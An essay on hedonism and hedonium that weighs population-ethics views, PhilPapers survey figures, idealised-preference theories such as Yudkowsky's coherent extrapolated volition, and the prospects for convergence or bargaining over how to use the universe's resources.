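Even someone who thinks that only well-being matters has to decide how to combine the well-being of different beings. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) studies how people compare worlds with different numbers of happy and unhappy inhabitants, and points out that ranking such worlds is difficult.

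A hedonist could care about average well-being instead of the sum. Imagine a billion people with a well-being of 10, and hedonium minds with a well-being of 100. Adding 99 billion of these minds raises the average from 10 to 99.1, but adding another 900 billion raises it only to about 99.9. This hedonist therefore has little reason to convert the whole universe once a small part of it is full of bliss. But her view also has the ugly implication that getting rid of the original billion people would be an improvement, because it would raise the average to 100.

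Other hedonists count pain more heavily than pleasure. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Carl Shulman with the word "dolorium", for resources arranged to produce as much pain as possible. Suppose a project to make hedonium has a 1% chance of going wrong and producing an equal amount of pain instead. This is an excellent gamble if pain and pleasure count equally, but if a unit of pain outweighs more than 99 units of pleasure, it would be better not to attempt the project.

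### New minds and existing people

Many philosophers think we have reason to make existing people happy but no similar reason to create new happy people. Jan Narveson defended a view of this kind in the 1970s, and Singer's debit model treated new preferences in much the same way. A hedonist who agrees will want existing people to have as much pleasure as possible, but she won't think leaving a galaxy lifeless is a loss to anyone.

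The usual difficulty for this view is that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to create a being who would suffer all its life, although that being doesn't exist yet either. If its future pain counts against creating it, we need to explain why another being's future pleasure wouldn't count in favour of creating that being. Anyone who agrees with Singer that a universe of flourishing people is better than an empty one also accepts that creating happy beings can add value.

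Counting new beings for less than existing people makes little difference when there are enough new beings. Suppose hedonium minds would outnumber people by a trillion to one, and each counts for a thousandth as much as an equally happy person. Their combined claim is still a billion times greater. A hedonist who wants to resist hedonium on these grounds has to give new beings no positive weight or limit how much their happiness can add up to.

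### Limits on maximising

A hedonist can think that a universe of hedonium would be the best one possible and still think it wrong to create it. Readers of *What I did in the hedonium shockwave*, a short story on LessWrong, disagreed about whether such a universe would be best. One praised the story for making the horror of the conversion clear. Another still thought a universe full of matter having the best and most meaningful experience possible would be clearly better than one containing quadrillions of particular people with wonderful lives. But this reader also thought it wrong to convert existing people by force, because nobody has the right to decide what happens to other people's property.

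This reader seems to be an experientialist rather than a hedonist, since the experience has to be meaningful as well as pleasant. But hedonists can also distinguish between what would be best and what we may do. In the 2020 survey, 56.0% of philosophers would not push the man off the footbridge to save five people, and 22.0% would. People who refuse to kill one person to save five are unlikely to approve of killing everyone for the sake of minds that don't exist yet.

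Rights give much less protection to lifeless matter. A supporter of hedonium can propose to leave every inhabited solar system alone and convert only the matter outside them, which is almost all matter. Objectors would have to argue that future generations have a claim to that matter, or that someone has promised it for another use. Neither argument seems hopeless, but both are much weaker than the objection to killing people. Respect for rights may therefore limit where people can make hedonium without ruling it out.

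A hedonist could also be an egoist, and Sidgwick could not rule out egoism. An egoistic hedonist would want bliss for herself but would have no reason of her own to create blissful strangers.

### Whether repeated bliss keeps its value

LessWrong describes hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness. Mill would have objected to filling the universe with it. If the pleasures of friendship and understanding are by nature more valuable than simpler ones, as he thought, we should use the matter to make minds that can enjoy them, even if those minds had less pleasure in total.

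It's also unclear how to count identical pleasures. If two minds have exactly the same experience, it is natural to say that there is twice as much pleasure. But someone might say that this is one experience happening in two places, so a perfectly uniform universe would be no better than a small piece of it. That view would remove the reason to fill the universe with hedonium, but it also implies that making an exact copy of someone in agony does no further harm, which is hard to believe.

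Supporters of hedonium tend to emphasise its intensity. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), a post on the consciousness blog Qualia Computing, points out that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. It then asks whether anyone would want a far more intense bliss to stop if it were available indefinitely, and whether they should.

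Probably nobody who was feeling it would. That supports the claim that the bliss is good for whoever has it, but it is weak evidence that nothing else matters, because the same test would favour the life of Parfit's addict. It also leaves open whether we should create new beings to feel this bliss.

An earlier post, Qualia Computing's *Hedonium* (2017), argues that our brains are good at hiding from us what peak experiences are like, so words can only point towards them. This is a fair objection to people who reject hedonium because they imagine it as dull. By Mill's standard they aren't competent judges, since they have never felt anything like it, but neither have its supporters. The post's examples of what hedonium might be like include children's laughter and a lover's promise of everlasting loyalty. These examples appeal to us partly because they involve a child and a lover, and hedonium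 would contain neither.

A hedonist who adds up pleasure may not even want it to be intense. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers what follows if better experiences cost disproportionately more to produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a mind costs 25 units of energy, and that giving it a pleasure of level *x* costs another *x*². The pleasure produced per unit of energy is

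*x* / (25 + *x*²)

Pleasure per unit of energy is greatest when *x* is 5. With 850 units of energy, one could make 17 minds at level 5, for a total of 85, or two minds at level 20, for a total of 40, so the maximiser would choose the mediocre experiences. Trammell adds that if there is only a limited period in which to spread through space, expansion brings diminishing returns, and it becomes worthwhile to put more into each planet.

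So someone who supports hedonium because she imagines ecstasy might find that her principles favour an enormous number of minds feeling mild pleasure. If only ecstasy appeals to her, she cares about something besides the total amount of pleasure.

### Whether hedonium would feel anything

*Hedonium* in its usual sense has to be conscious. If engineers filled the universe with matter that showed the outward signs of pleasure but felt nothing, a hedonist would consider the result worthless.

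*Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this problem is easier than it looks if illusionism is true. As the post describes them, illusionists agree that a burn really hurts, but deny that the hurting is something immaterial that no account of the brain's workings could capture. On this view, a pain is a certain physical state. To build a mind that feels pleasure, we would then need to find out how pleasure works and make a system that works that way. The post argues that we could make hedonium, but doesn't endorse filling the universe with it at the expense of every other source of value.

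Most philosophers seem to reject the starting point. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.4% of respondents said there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, and 29.8% said there isn't. The hard problem is roughly that of explaining why physical processes come with any experience at all. People who accept it can still think machines could feel pleasure, but may doubt that anyone could check.

The survey also asked which groups have some conscious members, and 1,092 philosophers answered.

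| Group | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |

About a third took neither side on future AI systems, and opinion may well have changed since 2020. The figures for flies and worms are also relevant if hedonium has only the faculties that pleasure requires, as in Bostrom's example. A philosopher who doubts that a worm feels anything might also doubt that such a simple mind does, whatever it was made of. But the question about future AI systems covers sophisticated machines that have little in common with hedonium, and hedonium could in principle be made of living tissue.

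Doubt about whether hedonium is conscious has less effect on someone who maximises expected value. If conscious hedonium would produce a thousand times as much pleasure as ordinary happy lives made from the same matter, she should prefer hedonium as long as the chance that it is conscious is above one in a thousand. Most people would want a much higher chance before turning a galaxy into it.

### What the other theories would build

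Desire theorists and objective list theorists face a similar choice if they add up well-being and maximise it. A preference utilitarian's version of hedonium would maximise satisfied preferences, and the way to do that with the fewest resources is to create minds that want very little. A mind whose only wish is for seven to be a prime number always has its wish satisfied. It need not enjoy anything, so a universe full of such minds might contain no pleasure.

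Desire theorists have several ways to avoid this. They can count only desires about one's own life, though it would be almost as easy to create minds that want only to stay as they are. They can count only what a mind would want if it were well informed, but someone could design minds whose desires would stay the same however much they learned. The debit model works better because it counts no gain from creating a desire and then satisfying it, though Singer himself later rejected it.

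An objective list theorist who wanted to maximise well-being would want minds rich in knowledge and friendship. Uniform matter could not provide these, since friendship needs at least two minds and knowledge needs something to know. But she would still look for the arrangement that counted as friendship and used the fewest resources, perhaps a pair of minds that knew each other well and cared about each other, and make as many copies as she could. Many people would probably find this almost as disturbing as hedonium. If so, the mass production is partly what disturbs them, and they could object to it whichever theory of well-being they held.

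She might even end up with hedonium. Suppose the same resources could make 1,000 minds that score 10 for pleasure and 0 for friendship, or 10 minds that score 10 for both. If the two goods have equal weight, each simple mind has a well-being of 5 and each richer mind has 10, so the totals are 5,000 and 100. The richer minds have the higher total only if pleasure has less than 1% of the weight. These numbers are invented, but simple minds would presumably take fewer resources to make, and the difference could be larger than in this example.

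To avoid the conclusion that we should fill the world with pleasure, a list theorist needs more than friendship on her list. She can say that no amount of pleasure makes up for the loss of friendship, or that pleasure is worth little without the other goods, as in Parfit's hybrid theory. She can also reject one of the premises about adding up or maximising well-being.

### How many philosophers might accept the premises

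None of the survey's 100 questions was about hedonium or about population ethics, which is the study of how to compare worlds with different inhabitants. The question closest to the premise about maximising was on normative ethics. Of the 1,741 philosophers who answered it, 37.0% chose virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism. Many chose more than one, and only 21.4% chose consequentialism alone.

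Since 12.7% endorsed hedonism or experientialism, anywhere from 0 to 12.7% could accept both that view and consequentialism. If the two answers were independent, the share would be 0.127 × 0.306, or 3.9%, which is about 38 of the 967 people who answered the well-being question.

The true share is probably higher, because the classical utilitarians held both views and people who learn one from them often learn the other. The survey offers some indirect support, since consequentialism correlates at 0.49 with the Humean view of practical reason, and Humeans tend to reject the objective list. But this may only mean that consequentialists favour desire theory.

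The size of the correlation between hedonism and consequentialism would narrow the range. If *r* is that correlation, and *p* and *q* are the shares who accept each view, the share who accept both is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The square root comes to about 0.153 here.

| Assumed correlation | Accept both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 9.3% |

The editors' list of the strongest correlations between answers goes down to 0.35, and this pair isn't on it, so the share is probably below about 9%. This figure is approximate because the editors calculated their correlations from finer scores than yes or no.

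The share falls further if we add the belief that some future AI systems are conscious. If that belief were independent of the others, the share would be 0.039 × 0.392 = 1.5%, or about 15 of 967 people. A correlation of 0.35 between the first two views would raise it to 3.6%.

Even these few philosophers need not support hedonium. Some will be experientialists who value understanding, some will be consequentialists who value beauty, and some will doubt that creating happy beings does any good. The calculation also leaves out people who might support hedonium for other reasons, such as a list theorist who maximises, or a deontologist who thinks converting lifeless matter violates no duty. So it's a rough estimate of how many hold the views that most naturally lead to hedonium, not of how many would want it.

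### Direct polls

No published poll seems to have asked philosophers about hedonium by name. The closest experiment on non-philosophers is Inglis's in China, where only about one in twenty participants approved of a future of constant drug-like highs. Some of the others may have objected to what would happen to existing people, and might still approve of filling an empty galaxy with bliss.

*Survey Results: Suffering Vs. Oblivion* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a poll question closer to the premise about adding up well-being. Respondents chose between a world of 100 trillion trillion beings, all miserable but not quite enough to wish they had never been born, and a world of one million happy beings who considered it a utopia. If each miserable life were worth 0.001 and each happy one 100, the larger world would contain 10²³ units of well-being and the smaller one 10⁸,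 so anyone who simply adds up well-being would have to choose the larger.

But a hedonist who adds up well-being could reasonably choose the utopia. People can be glad they were born even though their lives contain more pain than pleasure. If that is true of the miserable beings, a hedonist will count each of their lives as a loss. The author expected respondents to be split, with strong feelings on both sides. Even a clear majority for one world would not have shown what respondents thought of hedonium, which is supposed to contain no misery.

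## From philosophers' opinions to what idealised human preferences would conclude

Most philosophers reject hedonism, and very few seem to hold the combination of views that leads most naturally to hedonium. Whether people's idealised preferences would follow the same pattern depends on how idealisation would change those preferences. Philosophers have defined idealisation in several ways, and some versions would give people experiences and abilities that no philosopher has had.

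### Ideal advisers

In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts about something she wants, without anyone telling her what to value. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. For example, someone who wants to be a surgeon because his father was one might lose or keep that desire once he has properly imagined the work.

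One difficulty is that a well-informed version of a person may not want things that would help the actual person. Someone who knew everything, for example, would not want an encyclopaedia. In 1986, Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

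Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in 1994. He held that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together well. He also thought that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. His theory can't guarantee this convergence, and without it, there are no such reasons on his account.

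Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of these theories have both overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles. An ideal adviser's opinion that something is good for a person might be evidence that it is, as a doctor's opinion would be, or it might be what makes it good for her. Reichlin, who treats desires only as evidence, prefers the considered judgments of ordinary people to the verdict of an ideally rational spectator. He thinks judging the value of friendship may partly involve the emotions people feel in a friendship. A list theorist who agrees could accept that idealised people would give up on friendship and still think they were wrong to do so.

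### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed idealised preferences as the goal for a very powerful AI. He did not trust any group of programmers to choose moral principles for everyone, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want and act on that. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

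For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition means that the AI has to model people influencing one another, because Yudkowsky did not want to know what each person would decide alone.

He suggested three measures of how far to trust a prediction:

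- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are.
- **Muddle** is how far those wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. This differs from majority rule because a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also thought it should take more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we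 have.

Hedonium is a very narrow target, and many people would find the case for it baffling. Under these rules, the AI would not make it even if idealised humanity had an 80% chance of valuing it. At most, the AI might keep the option open by making sure nobody used up all the matter on something else. A determined minority could probably prevent hedonium, so its supporters would need something close to a consensus.

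However, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about these rules by the time he published the essay, as he said in the text. He had come to see them as a description of a pleasant society, whereas the AI's first task would be to ask what arrangement people want. He worried that requiring compromise from the start would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. So a strong enough agreement might override the caution about narrow targets. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to discover.

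### What the result may depend on

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel objected that no single adviser could have all the information these theories require. To compare possible lives, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, but having some experiences makes it impossible to have others. The orphan is content to remain a monk because he knows no other life, so an adviser who has already lived as a cook can't find out what his contentment is like. If she lives as the monk first, her later lives may change how she remembers that one. We could imagine erasing her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but nobody knows how a person would react to that, or whether her reaction would deserve any authority.

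The order in which an adviser learns things may therefore affect her advice. The experiments on trolley cases make this more plausible, because many philosophers judged the same two short stories differently depending on which they read first.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that it also matters who receives the information. A cold person and a warm one could know the same facts about friendship and still respond differently. If full information would change someone's character, her fully informed self may be so unlike her that she has no reason to care what it recommends. Railton's Lonnie can recognise himself in a Lonnie who knows about dehydration, but perhaps not in a being that has lived a million lives.

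Joe Carlsmith asks how we could choose between ways of idealising someone. The facts alone don't determine how she should weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases when she reflects. We could rely on her present views, but those may conflict or be mistaken. We could instead use the views she would have after idealisation, but this is circular, and a bad procedure can lead her to endorse it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, for example, may sincerely believe that the brainwashing enlightened her.

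In one of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in a bliss machine usually come to think that bliss is the highest good. They may have learned how good it is, or the machine may have given them something like an addiction that they are glad to have. People who disagree about which of these happened can still agree on exactly what the machine will do, so predicting the change doesn't settle the question. Idealised people may well be hedonists if idealisation includes time in the machine, but they may not be if it excludes the machine as a distortion. Anyone who specifies the procedure has to make this choice, and it is hard to make neutrally.

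Idealised preferences can still be useful despite these objections. As Carlsmith says, a person's possible idealised selves could disagree about a great deal while hardly any of them wanted to eat as many bricks as possible. When nearly every reasonable procedure leads to the same answer, we don't need to choose between them. But whether hedonism is true is one of the questions on which the procedures seem most likely to differ, because of cases like the bliss machine.

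### How philosophers differ from idealised humanity

Philosophers differ from an idealised human population in at least six ways that could affect support for hedonism.

| Feature | Surveyed philosophers | Idealised humanity | Likely effect on support for hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Academics, mostly analytic | Everyone | Slightly higher |
| Starting values | 19% theists | Mostly religious | Lower, if religious values survive |
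| Information | The main arguments and cases | All relevant facts | Unknown |
| Time | A career at most | Perhaps millions of years | Unknown |
| Social pressure | Teachers, colleagues, journals | Depends on the procedure | Slightly higher |
| Extreme pleasure | Little experience | Perhaps a great deal | Higher |

Including everyone, not just philosophers, would probably increase support for hedonism a little, because people without philosophical training gave happiness a lot of weight when they rated other people's lives. But students were only slightly more willing than philosophers to enter Nozick's experience machine.

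The values people hold before idealisation probably count against hedonism. In the PhilPapers survey, 18.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.9% towards atheism, whereas most of the world's people belong to a religion. Many religions teach that holiness or closeness to God matters more than pleasure. Whether these values would survive idealisation depends partly on whether God exists, which is disputed. If God exists, full information would presumably make everyone a theist, and if not, it might leave very few theists.

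More information might not resolve much of the disagreement, because the standard cases already specify the facts that matter. Hedonists and their critics agree on all the facts about Nagel's betrayed man and still disagree about whether his life is going badly. Fully explaining why people have these intuitions might help more, but if Kahane is right, the explanation could discredit the belief that pain is bad as easily as the belief that real friendship is good.

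With more time, people could discover arguments that nobody has thought of, and we can't say which theory those would favour. But reflection could also change people's minds for reasons unrelated to the merits of the theories, which would help whichever theory has least support. Of the philosophers who endorsed exactly one theory, about 13% chose hedonism or experientialism and 66% chose the objective list. Suppose that long reflection reassigned 30% of them at random, in equal numbers, to the three theories. Support for hedonism or experientialism would grow to about 19%, while support for the objective list would fall to about 57%. So a rise in support for hedonism would not always mean that people had found something in its favour.

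Social pressure within philosophy probably reduces support for hedonism, since many students first meet it as the view that the experience machine refutes. Respondents to the survey could answer anonymously, but anonymity can't undo the influence of what they were taught. Removing the pressure should increase support for hedonism somewhat. It is unclear how much of the pressure an ideal procedure would remove, since Yudkowsky wanted people to keep influencing one another because he thought social life helps make people kinder.

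The difference between philosophers and idealised people is largest for extreme pleasure. Idealised people who had felt it would meet Mill's standard for judging hedonium, which no philosopher does. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the objective list, because it generally gives no lasting satisfaction. Bliss engineered to last for centuries might not have this defect, so even a committed list theorist could change his mind about it.

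But if idealised people could try extreme pleasure, they could presumably also try kinds of understanding and intimacy that nobody has yet had, and might value those just as highly. Experiencing extreme pain might convince them that preventing agony matters far more than producing bliss, which would make them hedonists who were wary of any project that risked creating suffering.

On balance, idealised people would probably support hedonism somewhat more than philosophers do. Reaching a majority would take a very large change. Even if no hedonist or experientialist changed sides, 42% of the other philosophers who endorsed exactly one theory would have to join them. That could happen if everyone spent time in something like Carlsmith's machine, but the other differences between philosophers and idealised people don't seem large enough to cause such a change.

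### What is true, what people would believe and what they would want

The survey bears on three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Is hedonism true?
2. Would people believe it after idealisation?
3. Would they then want someone to make hedonium?

Hedonism might be true even if idealised people would reject it, for instance because they had inherited a conviction that real friendship matters and no amount of reflection could remove it. They might also accept hedonism even if it were false, because a bliss machine had changed them.

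What people believe about value can also differ from what they want. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse point out that even if hedonism about well-being is correct, people might prefer, perhaps reasonably, not to turn themselves into machines for generating good experiences. They also imagine someone choosing a birthday present for her partner. She suspects that after countless years of reflection she would find no justification for putting her partner's interests above a stranger's, and would spend the money differently, but few people in her position would cancel the present.

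In Railton's version of idealisation, a person's idealised self considers what she would want for her actual self. An idealised person who longed to become hedonium might still not want it for people who would be terrified of the change. So we have to decide whether "idealised preferences" means what idealised people would want for themselves or what they would want for us.

The survey's well-being question was about what is true, and the answers show what philosophers believed after some reflection. The experience machine question was about what respondents would do, but only with their own lives. Neither question covers the further premises that lead from hedonism to hedonium.

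### How moral realists and anti-realists read the survey

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.1% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Realists and anti-realists have reason to use the results on well-being differently.

A realist, who thinks there is a truth about what is good for people, can treat philosophers as imperfect sources of evidence about it. It doesn't matter much that philosophers are unlike the rest of humanity, just as it doesn't matter that astronomers are. Her main worry is whether they are reliable and whether their errors are independent. If they are reliable enough, the majority in favour of the objective list is some evidence that hedonism is false, and idealised people should reject hedonism too, provided that idealisation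 helps people find the truth.

For an anti-realist who thinks that what is good depends on what people would value after reflection, philosophers are a sample of people who have started reflecting, so it matters a great deal that they are unrepresentative. If Buddhist monks or Nigerian Pentecostals started from other values, they might reach different conclusions without making any mistake, and the survey would reveal little about them. Shared training is also a problem, because the anti-realist can't tell how much of philosophers' agreement comes from reflection and how much from the training.

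Realists and anti-realists would also interpret the minority of hedonists and experientialists differently. A realist who accepts the objective list will think this minority has made a mistake, which better reflection should correct. An anti-realist can think their values really are different, and expect a similar minority among idealised people.

In practice the division is less tidy. Of the 1,024 philosophers who answered a more detailed question in the PhilPapers survey, 31.6% endorsed naturalist realism and 26.6% non-naturalism. Naturalist realists think moral facts are part of the natural world, and some, such as Railton, think these include facts about what people would want under ideal conditions. Another 20.8% endorsed constructivism, which holds roughly that moral truths are what people would accept if they reasoned in the right way. So quite a few philosophers who believe in moral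 truth may think it depends on idealised attitudes. Only the non-naturalists are clearly committed to moral truths that would hold whatever anyone wanted. Even they might have a different view about what is good for a person, because the question was about morality.

The survey also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 70.2% of respondents said they can. If they are right, two people could have the same information, reason without mistakes, and still reach different views about well-being. At most 29.8% of respondents think the same evidence rules out rational disagreement, since the remainder includes people who gave some other answer. Those who do think so have a strong reason to expect fully informed and rational people to share beliefs, but less reason to expect them to share preferences, because people with identical beliefs may still want different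 things.

The 70.2% figure is only mild evidence against convergence, because the question was whether people *can* rationally disagree. Someone may answer yes because she is thinking of two detectives with a few ambiguous clues. She could still think that only one view would be rational once they had all the evidence, or that the arguments about well-being already favour one theory decisively.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

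In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and that much of the remaining disagreement may result from factual mistakes. But they think this gives little reason to expect lasting agreement. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so hedonists and preference theorists can both want to cure a disease without agreeing on what health is for. With much better technology, each group could pursue its own goal directly. The hedonist's ideal life might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the preference theorist would see little value in it.

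They also think that people seem close together partly because nobody has reflected for very long. If two people start from the same place and walk in directions that differ by ten degrees, they will be only 1.7 metres apart after each has walked ten metres, but 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

Some of the present agreement may also depend on the need to get along with other people. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If outside pressure can change sincere beliefs, some of today's agreement may disappear once people no longer depend on one another's approval.

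AI could give people far more opportunity to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of what she would think after millions of years, from different starting points. AI advisers could correct factual errors and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would acknowledge. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. They might also ignore conclusions that they can't follow. The Forethought essay compares explaining such conclusions to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. More reflection could therefore make each person's view more coherent without making different people's views converge.

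Their main argument covers both possibilities about moral truth:

1. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. People who learned it might not act on it, or they might avoid learning it.
2. If there are no objective moral truths, nothing would draw people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to exactly the same view.
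3. So it is unlikely that most people would come to hold the right view and act on it.

The first step depends on a connection between belief and motivation that philosophers dispute. In the PhilPapers survey, 41.0% thought moral judgments necessarily motivate the person who makes them, and 39.3% denied it.

To support the second step, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. If there are no objective answers, they probably won't agree on all of this. Two supporters of hedonium might each want to fill the universe with it but think the other's version is nearly worthless.

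This is a good argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one, so even small disagreements would lose most of the value. People could reject hedonium with far less agreement. A Catholic, a preference utilitarian and a wilderness lover could all oppose it while wanting very different things done with the galaxies.

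MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that humans would converge with one another without also converging with aliens or AIs. They think that what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one precise view. That would take something outside human nature, such as decisive arguments or a goodness that anyone can feel in certain experiences, and an alien could presumably appreciate those too. If this is right, reflection would lead either to many different human answers or to one that is not specifically human. If people can feel goodness in their experiences, that would favour hedonism or experientialism over the other theories. The Forethought essay gives the idea of felt goodness some credit but warns against being confident in it.

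It also recommends acting mostly as if many humans, aliens and AIs would converge under good conditions, because if they would, the future would be worth more and people could do more to improve it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had already objected to a similar argument, which claims that we lose nothing by betting on convergence. Someone who firmly believes that friendship matters could lose what she cares about if she deferred to a process that abandoned it, though the argument may hold for someone who is unsure what she values.

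In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question Moorhouse about the series that includes the essay. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for "worthy successors" with very different values. The first group might think a future run by AIs was empty even if it resulted from a lot of moral reflection. They therefore have a reason to limit how far idealisation may change people. If the idealised versions of both groups agreed but were no longer recognisably human, that agreement would not satisfy them.

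### What to do if people stay divided

One possibility is to do nothing on the disputed question. If Yudkowsky's AI found humanity's extrapolated wishes too chaotic, it would leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. This makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, but it isn't neutral, because stars go on burning their fuel in the meantime. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible will count that as an enormous loss, while someone who cares only about existing people may see no loss.

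Groups could also bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade than about convergence, because groups often want different things from the same universe. Suppose most people would be almost fully satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant and varied society, while a small group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

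If the minority were hedonists, this bargain could produce an enormous amount of hedonium even though most idealised people did not want any. The bargain would fail if the majority also wanted as many galaxies as possible, or found hedonium so repugnant that they thought it should not exist anywhere.

Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes still gain by making something they both value. The Forethought essay gives the example of hedonists and objective list theorists who agree to create beings that are very blissful and very wise. One way to choose the terms is Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal.

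Suppose hedonists control 13% of the resources and list theorists 87%, and each group's satisfaction is proportional to the resources that go to what it wants. Without a deal, the hedonists get 0.13 of their ideal and the list theorists 0.87. Suppose also that beings who are both blissful and wise are 80% as good as the ideal by each group's standard and, for simplicity, that hedonists see nothing of value in the list theorists' own ideal. If a share *x* of the resources goes to the shared beings and the rest to the list theorists' ideal, the hedonists get 0.8*x* and the list theorists get 1 − 0.2*x*. Nash bargaining then chooses the *x* that maximises

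(0.8*x* − 0.13)(0.13 − 0.2*x*)

This is greatest when *x* is about 0.41. The hedonists' satisfaction rises from 13% to about 32%, the list theorists' rises from 87% to 92%, and nobody makes any hedonium.

These figures assume that the shared beings are good by both standards. With proportional preferences like these, both groups can gain only if the two percentages add up to more than 100. They do at 80% each, but at 40% each both groups would do better to keep their own resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think large gains are unlikely when both groups want as much as possible of something very specific. A mind that produced the most pleasure for the resources it used would probably have little capacity left for wisdom.

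The timing of the bargain also matters. Today, most people would trade their share of distant galaxies for a modest improvement in their own lives, so a minority that wanted the galaxies could get them by offering little in return. Once people are so rich that their ordinary wants are satisfied, they may start to want galaxies for themselves, and the minority would have to offer more.

If bargaining fails, people could divide the resources and let each group use its own share. Hedonists with 13% of the galaxies could turn them into hedonium, and everyone else could use the remaining 87% differently. This requires everyone to tolerate what the others do, and most people would probably want at least a rule against creating beings who suffer. Under majority rule, the majority could ban hedonium, even in galaxies that nobody else had a use for. The same beliefs about well-being could therefore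 lead to anything from no hedonium to hedonium in most of the reachable universe, depending on the procedure.

Bargaining also rewards threats. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Hedonists would be easy to blackmail like this, because anyone able to make hedonium could probably also make dolorium. If they give in, they lose resources, and if they refuse and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the suffering could outweigh whatever they gained from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

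All these arrangements also depend on every view having someone to represent it. Suppose 13% of people would be hedonists after reflection, but only five people, chosen at random, decide what happens to the galaxies. The chance that none of them is a hedonist is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. With a hundred people, the chance would be less than one in a million.
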